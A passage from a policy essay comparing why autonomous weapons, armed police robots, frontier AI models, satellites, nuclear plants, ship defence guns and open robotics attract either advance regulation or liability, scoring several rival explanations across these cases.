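Whether autonomous weapons pose a systemic or an existential risk matters in practice because Petit's remedy for systemic harms is to try rules on a small scale and measure the results. This works for delivery robots in a test zone, but an arms race can't be confined to one, and a government's rivals would arm while it waited for the results.

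### What governments say

Governments talk mostly about law and civilians. Nobody appears to have counted how often their statements mention a risk to humanity, but the texts they negotiate give a rough idea. The elements adopted by the CCW's expert group in September 2026 concern humanitarian law, human control and accountability. Dignity is less prominent in them because the group dropped the reference to ethical considerations. The General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons called for considering legal, technological, ethical, humanitarian and security perspectives.

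In its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, the UN General Assembly raised systemic risks but did not mention human extinction. It expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to non-state groups. Altmann and Sauer described similar dangers in 2017.

Warnings that autonomous weapons threaten humanity itself come mainly from outside governments. Texas Public Radio reports that Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy and humanitarian groups have described the issue as existential. The Pope is a partial exception, because the Holy See is a party to the CCW. Austria, another exception, called its 2024 conference on autonomous weapons "Humanity at the Crossroads", and its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, spoke of the "Oppenheimer moment of our generation", a reference to the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb.

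Governments may be more worried than their statements at the CCW suggest, because the CCW is a humanitarian law treaty and diplomats there have a reason to keep to its subject. The General Assembly has no such limit. Its members addressed nuclear danger in 2025, but in a separate resolution on nuclear command systems, which 46 fewer states supported than the resolution on autonomous weapons.

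## What explains the difference between the two debates?

Petit suggests that the debates differ because of the scale of harm. That may be incomplete, since governments seldom argue at the UN that autonomous weapons could end humanity, yet many of them want rules in advance. There are at least six other explanations, and several could be true at once. Comparing robot gardeners with attack drones makes it hard to tell which explanations are right, because the machines differ in almost every respect. Machines that combine features of both settings make better comparisons. An armed police robot, for example, is used domestically but can be built to kill.

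### The rival explanations

Petit's account would lead us to expect rules in advance for machines that could harm much of a population or all of humanity, and lawsuits for machines that harm a few people at a time.

The philosopher Peter Asaro, who co-founded a committee that campaigns for robot arms control, offers two alternative explanations, one of which concerns courts. "You don't really have liability in war," he says in Davey's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (2016). An army could sue the supplier of a bad weapon, but Asaro thinks that a person the weapon wrongly targeted has no real legal recourse. Makers of self-driving cars, by contrast, must worry about class actions, and Volvo intended to accept strict liability. On this view, people ask for rules in advance when victims can't go to court or the wrongdoer can't pay.

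Asaro also attributes the difference to the purpose of the machines. Engineers design self-driving cars to be safe, whereas with a weapon "you're intending to do harm". If a car kills a pedestrian, a court can ask what went wrong, but a drone that kills the soldier it was sent to find has worked as designed. Product liability doesn't cover a weapon that works, so anyone who objects to such killings has to ask for limits on the weapon itself.

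Petit's 2016 slide suggests that the debates also differ because people dispute the value of robots in war but hardly question the value of civilian ones. If many people don't want a machine, they argue about whether to ban it before they argue about who pays for its accidents.

Rivalry between states may also help explain the difference. Vihul, in *International Legal Regulation of Autonomous Technologies*, expects domestic law to govern civilian machines, with international law playing little part. Armies use autonomous machines abroad, amid competition between great powers and under international law, which changes slowly. A legislature can impose rules on every robot maker in its country, but no legislature can impose them on both Russia and the United States. If each state gains by deploying a weapon whatever its rivals do, states can avoid an arms race only by agreeing on limits beforehand.

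Some people object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds that compensation cannot address. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. If a firm's robot flattens a neighbour's fence, the firm can pay for a new fence, and the neighbour may be satisfied. But raising the compensation for a death from $2,500 to $249,000 would not resolve Heyns's objection.

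The last explanation is that domestic regulators already check many robots before they are used. A delivery drone needs authorisation and a factory robot must meet safety requirements, so lawyers are left to argue about who pays when those checks fail. Vihul notes that industrial robots and aircraft autopilots have worked for decades in strictly controlled environments. Armies, however, check their own weapons, and on this account people demand rules in advance for machines that no independent authority checks.

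### Shavell's factors for a robot and a weapon

Shavell's four factors for choosing between liability and regulation give a more exact version of Asaro's point about courts.

| Factor | Delivery robot that breaks a pedestrian's leg | Drone that kills a civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Can the injurer pay? | Usually, though a small maker may go bankrupt | Yes, the state has the money |
| Will the injurer face a suit it can lose? | Often, though experts cost too much for small claims | Rarely, because of immunity and the lack of a court |
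| Who knows more about the risk? | The maker | The army, which keeps its test results secret |
| Which system is cheaper to run? | Liability, if accidents are rare | Liability in principle, since inspectors would have to examine secret software |
| Which tool do the factors favour? | Liability, with some rules for poor makers | Rules, because the threat of a suit is so weak |

For drones, the main problem with liability is that the state may escape suit. In the earlier example, a state that paid $249,000 for every death had reason to spend $1,000 a drone on better recognition software. If it paid for only one death in 50, the software would save it about $25 per launch. The army's superior knowledge and the low cost of running courts do little to favor liability if the army doesn't expect to pay.

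This doesn't quite explain why diplomats want rules in advance, though, because those rules have the same weakness. If courts can't reach a state, inspectors can't either. Shavell's theory assumes a government above the injurer that can choose either tool, and there is no such government between states. So the case for a treaty must rest on something else, probably reciprocity. A state that breaks a ban gives its rivals a reason to deploy the weapon too, while a dead civilian's family can't threaten to respond in kind.

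### Armed police robots

In 2016 Dallas police used a robot to detonate explosives beside a sniper. According to *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022), it was the first time police had killed a suspect with a robot.

On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances. The police chief called this "a last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). The police wanted to put explosives, not guns, on robots and send them towards armed suspects when lives were at risk. The Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) reports that, after protests, the board voted unanimously a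 week later to ban lethal use for the time being. The board still let the police send robots to inspect dangerous places. In Oakland, the police had wanted shotguns on robots but settled for pepper spray after public opposition.

Scale doesn't explain this. A police robot would kill one suspect at a time, which is a discrete harm in Petit's scheme. Petit and De Cooman's own example of a discrete benefit is a delivery drone that spots a thief and alerts the police. Petit could reply that San Franciscans feared a wider militarisation of policing. But crashes by self-driving cars also alarm the public, and if alarm were enough to make a harm systemic, hardly any robot accident would count as discrete.

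Access to working courts doesn't explain the difference between the two debates either. San Francisco can pay damages, and the family of a suspect killed by its police can sue the city in an American court. Suing is not easy, because American law protects police officers from many claims, but it is far easier than suing Russia. Yet supporters and opponents in San Francisco argued about whether the police should have lethal robots at all, and hardly discussed compensation.

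Asaro's explanation based on purpose fits well, since police would have sent the robot to hurt someone. The moral explanation also fits, but protesters objected to "killer robots" even though an officer would have controlled the robot and decided when to set off the explosives. Their objection was therefore broader than Heyns's argument about machines deciding to kill. Asaro goes further in his slides, *Regulation and the Liability Problem for Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, and rules out any autonomous use of force by police robots. Police may kill only to prevent an imminent threat of death or serious injury, so a robot would have to judge what a person intends. He adds that most police killings are in self-defence, which a robot could hardly claim.

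State legislators have mostly followed San Francisco in preferring a ban. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would impose at least 18 months in prison on anyone who knowingly makes, sells or operates an armed robot. Police could still use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when somebody's life is in immediate danger. The bill exempts the Pentagon, the National Guard and defence contractors, so whether selling an armed robot is a crime could depend on the customer. It also lets anyone harmed by a violation sue, which adds liability to the ban.

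The Massachusetts House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1. It was still in a Senate committee in July, shortly before the formal session ended, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). The robot maker Boston Dynamics testified in support of a companion bill. In 2022, the company and several competitors had promised not to weaponise their machines. They also have a commercial reason to support a ban, since people who have seen a robot dog with a machine gun may not want any robot dog in their office.

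Legislators agree much less about police. In 2024 California's legislature passed a ban on armed robots without opposition, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He pointed out that officers sometimes use remote-controlled robots to drive armed suspects out of a building with less-lethal force (Putman, *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized drones*). In New York, one bill would ban armed robots but exempt the police and the military (Popular Science, *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*), while another would stop police from using them (Legilist, *S 3049*). This pattern fits the explanation based on value. Banning a private citizen's flamethrower robot is easy because hardly anyone defends it, but many people see some use for a police robot.

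The evidence on existing regulators is mixed. San Francisco's supervisors voted only because a new state law required elected officials to approve military-style police equipment. They already had the power to check the robots beforehand, and the public used that process to demand a ban instead of turning to liability. Checks elsewhere are patchy. Virginia and North Dakota ban lethal weapons on police drones, and KBIA's *St. Louis police first responder drones expected to fly by Friday* (2026) reports that the city's new policy forbids arming its drones. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones. But the digital rights group EFF, where Guariglia works, is right that much now depends on what manufacturers will allow. The chief executive of Skydio, a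 large supplier of police drones, said in 2026 that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones.

### Frontier AI models

Disputes about the most capable AI models, which are not robots, are mostly domestic and concern catastrophic harm. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks.

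On 12 November four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The groups cite the companies' own warnings. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said last year that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". The figure is only his guess, but it is awkward for Anthropic as a defendant.

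A coalition of nonprofits suing to stop the development of advanced AI is using existing law to try to get a rule in advance. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* quotes a plaintiff who asks the court to "apply existing law". The groups rely on California's unfair competition law, under which private plaintiffs can win an order to stop a practice but cannot win damages. A judge would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened, so the case lacks the usual advantage of liability, that a court can wait to see what the harm was.

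Governments are also combining liability for past harm with restrictions in advance. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes suits by eight states that seek financial penalties from OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. The states also want a court order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

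The scale of the possible harm explains this case well, since the plaintiffs seek a halt mainly because of the prospect of disaster for humanity. The explanation based on courts and money works at least as well. OpenAI can pay for harm to individual users, so victims sue it for damages, but neither OpenAI nor any insurer could pay for a catastrophe. This explains why the same company faces both debates at once. The lack of an established regulator fits too, because no federal agency licenses AI models as aviation authorities license airlines.

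Asaro's explanation based on purpose fails here. Nobody builds a chatbot to hurt people, although criminals may use one for that, so the explanation would lead us to expect an argument about compensation. The moral explanation also fails, because the plaintiffs object to the danger and would presumably stop objecting if the companies could show that their models were under control. The explanation based on contested value fits partly, since a billion people use AI and the groups want to halt more advanced models without taking away the current ones.

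Rivalry between states mostly discourages regulation. The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI heavily partly because it fears losing ground to China. Some people do demand an agreement with China, as rivalry might lead one to expect, but the plaintiffs want a California court to restrain only American companies.

### Satellites and nuclear plants

States have written treaties on liability for satellites and nuclear power, which suggests that liability between states is not pointless without a world court.

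Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim's government doesn't have to prove fault. It must prove fault if two satellites collide in orbit, presumably because both owners chose to accept the risks of space. Governments make claims through diplomats. If they can't agree within a year, either may demand a claims commission, but the commission's decision is binding only if both have agreed to that.

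The main test came on 24 January 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Radioactive pieces fell across a vast area, and Canada and the United States spent months searching for them. The search cost Canada about C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6 million for its extra costs, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability. That was about a fifth of what Canada had spent, but no court could have compelled the Soviet Union to pay anything.

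For nuclear power, states adopted the Paris Convention in 1960 and the Vienna Convention in 1963. Under both, the operator of a plant is liable for an accident even if nobody was careless, must carry insurance and normally owes no more than a fixed maximum. Victims in another member country sue in the country where the accident happened. They can generally sue only the operator, not the company that built a faulty reactor. The builder's protection is close to the immunity Calo wanted for makers of open robots, except that victims still have an insured defendant.

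These treaties failed in the worst nuclear accident because liability between states works only for those that sign up. The Soviet Union had joined neither convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid its neighbours nothing for contaminated farmland and livestock.

The treaties count against Asaro's view that courts explain the difference. States had no effective court for claims over falling satellites either, but they created liability rules, and for nuclear power they also chose which courts would hear claims. Victims of war may therefore lack a court partly because governments were willing to pay for accidents but not for attacks.

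States have also regulated space and nuclear technology more strictly when it is used for weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, while the 1972 Liability Convention only makes states pay for damage from their falling satellites. Treaties set liability for accidents at nuclear plants, but since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has barred most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The same governments, with the same rivalries and no world court, chose liability for accidents and prohibitions for weapons. The technology's purpose explains this choice, and so do its value and the moral objection to nuclear weapons. Rivalry also fits, because the Soviet Union gained nothing when its satellite fell on Canada but might have gained a lot from bombs in orbit.

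The scale of the harm explains only part of the difference. A falling satellite does discrete harm, so liability suits it. A nuclear accident can affect a continent, so on Petit's account one would expect rules in advance, and states do license nuclear plants strictly at home. But their first treaties on civilian nuclear accidents dealt with compensation, and the main treaty on plant safety came only in 1994. Existing regulators also explain only part of it. National authorities checked nuclear plants, which left states to settle compensation by treaty, but no Canadian authority could have inspected the satellite Cosmos 954 before launch.

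### Guns that defend ships

Many warships carry automatic guns to defend against missiles, such as the American Phalanx, which entered service in 1980. Once the crew switches it to automatic, the Phalanx detects fast-approaching objects by radar, its computer classifies them, and it fires at those classified as threats. It is an autonomous weapon by most definitions, but few people have called for a ban on it.

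The guns have caused serious accidents. During an exercise in 1996, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target. Both crew members ejected and survived, and the accident led to no campaign against the gun. An attack in 1987 shows its value. Two Iraqi missiles hit the USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx, but the crew had not switched it to automatic.

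Contested value fits this case as an explanation, because almost everyone accepts that the guns protect sailors. Scale fits too, since a short-range gun on the open sea can't harm many civilians. The moral objection barely arises, because the machine decides to destroy a missile, not a person.

Asaro's explanation based on courts fails again. Bystanders hurt by a Phalanx would face the same immunity as the families of Iran Air Flight 655, so we would expect demands for strict limits. The explanation based on existing regulators also fails, because only the navies check these guns. Rivalry partly fits. Every navy wants such guns whatever its rivals do, as in an arms race, but a gun that only defends a ship threatens only those who attack the ship.

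Purpose fits the case of the Phalanx only after a small correction. Asaro speaks of "any kind of weapon", which includes the Phalanx. The explanation works if the question is whether a machine is designed to harm people, because the Phalanx is not. The reaction to another defensive gun supports that correction. South Korea developed an automated sentry gun for its border with North Korea that detects people instead of missiles. Campaigners have cited it for years as a precursor of killer robots, although its maker said that a soldier decides whether to fire.

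### Open robots as a security risk

Open robots appear in both debates. Calo wanted to shield their makers from lawsuits so that outsiders could improve them. In January 2026, Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin, who works on arms control at SIPRI, examined the same openness as a danger in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*

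Righetti and Boulanin's examples are civilian tools that armies and armed groups have adopted. Ukrainian drone makers use Betaflight, a free program for flying small drones, in drones that crash into their targets. The Islamic State used shop-bought drones and open software for almost a decade. The Robot Operating System (ROS), free software for building robots, has a military version. Righetti and Boulanin acknowledge that military use isn't necessarily misuse, and Ukrainians defending a city would not consider their use of these tools to be misuse.

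Righetti and Boulanin point out that few groups can build a nuclear weapon, whereas any motivated person can make a mobile weapon from open designs and ordinary components. Biologists' preprint servers screen papers for dangerous content, but roboticists have no comparable practice. Righetti and Boulanin want roboticists to assess the risk before publishing. In one of the standard methods they describe, a researcher rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two. Open software for a surgical robot might score 1 for likelihood and 2 for severity, giving 2, a low risk. Software that guides drones by camera might score 3 on both, giving 9, and the researcher might then release it in stages, give it only to trusted users or not publish it.

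These are rules in advance, though voluntary ones. Liability would do little here, because the Islamic State will not pay damages and a volunteer who wrote a flight program in their spare time cannot. Asaro's explanations based on courts and on the robot's purpose both fit. A drone carrying a bomb is meant to kill and its owner is beyond the reach of the courts, whereas Calo's household robot usually knocks over a visitor by accident, and the victim may have a defendant worth suing. The explanation based on scale also fits, since Righetti and Boulanin grade the risk by how much harm misuse could do. So does the one based on the lack of a regulator, because they complain that robotics has no specific rules on the problem.

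The value of open robots explains less of the difference. Righetti and Boulanin admire openness almost as much as Calo does and think that closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging, yet they still want safeguards in advance. The moral explanation doesn't account for their position, since they weigh risks against benefits. Rivalry between states doesn't either, because they mostly worry that openness will help people who could not otherwise build a weapon.

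The two proposals are legally compatible. The Massachusetts bill would punish people who knowingly arm a robot, but not the maker of an open platform that a customer secretly armed, and Calo would probably approve of that. But immunity removes one reason for makers to add safeguards against armed use, such as software that keeps a drone away from crowds, so the security risk is an argument against shielding makers completely.

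### Which explanations fit best?

In the table, "Yes" means that an explanation would have led one to expect what happened. A "Partly" counts as half.

| Explanation | Police robots | Frontier AI | Satellites and nuclear plants | Ship guns | Open robots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people by design | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Contested value | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | 4 |
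| Scale of harm | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| Moral objection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| No existing regulator | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | 3 |
| No court or solvent defendant | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Rivalry between states | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | 2 |

The order is less certain than it looks from the scores, because there are only five cases and another judge might score several of them differently. Asaro's explanation based on purpose scores 4 only with the words "to people" added. In his original wording, it would fail on ship guns and drop to 3, below the explanation based on scale.

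Contested value has a high score because people who want to ban a machine nearly always doubt its value, so the explanation comes close to restating the demand for a ban. It doesn't explain why people doubt the value of a police robot with explosives but not of a warship's gun, so the other explanations have to account for that difference.

Purpose alone doesn't explain why people want rules in advance for frontier AI, where nobody intends the harm but nobody could pay for it. Police robots would kill one person at a time but on purpose, so scale alone doesn't explain the demand for rules there. Suppose people ask for rules in advance when a machine is meant to harm people or could do more harm than anyone could repair. That fits police robots, frontier AI, ship guns and open robots. It also fits satellites, and nuclear plants as long as one counts the licences they need at home. A rule with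 two conditions will naturally fit more cases than a rule with one, so this is weaker support than it looks, but neither condition was invented to make the rule fit.

Rivalry between states and the lack of international courts do little to explain what people ask for, but they help explain which proposals are adopted. San Francisco's supervisors reversed their policy on lethal robots in one week because they could bind their own police. The parties to the CCW spent three years on non-binding elements, and any one of them could still block a treaty.
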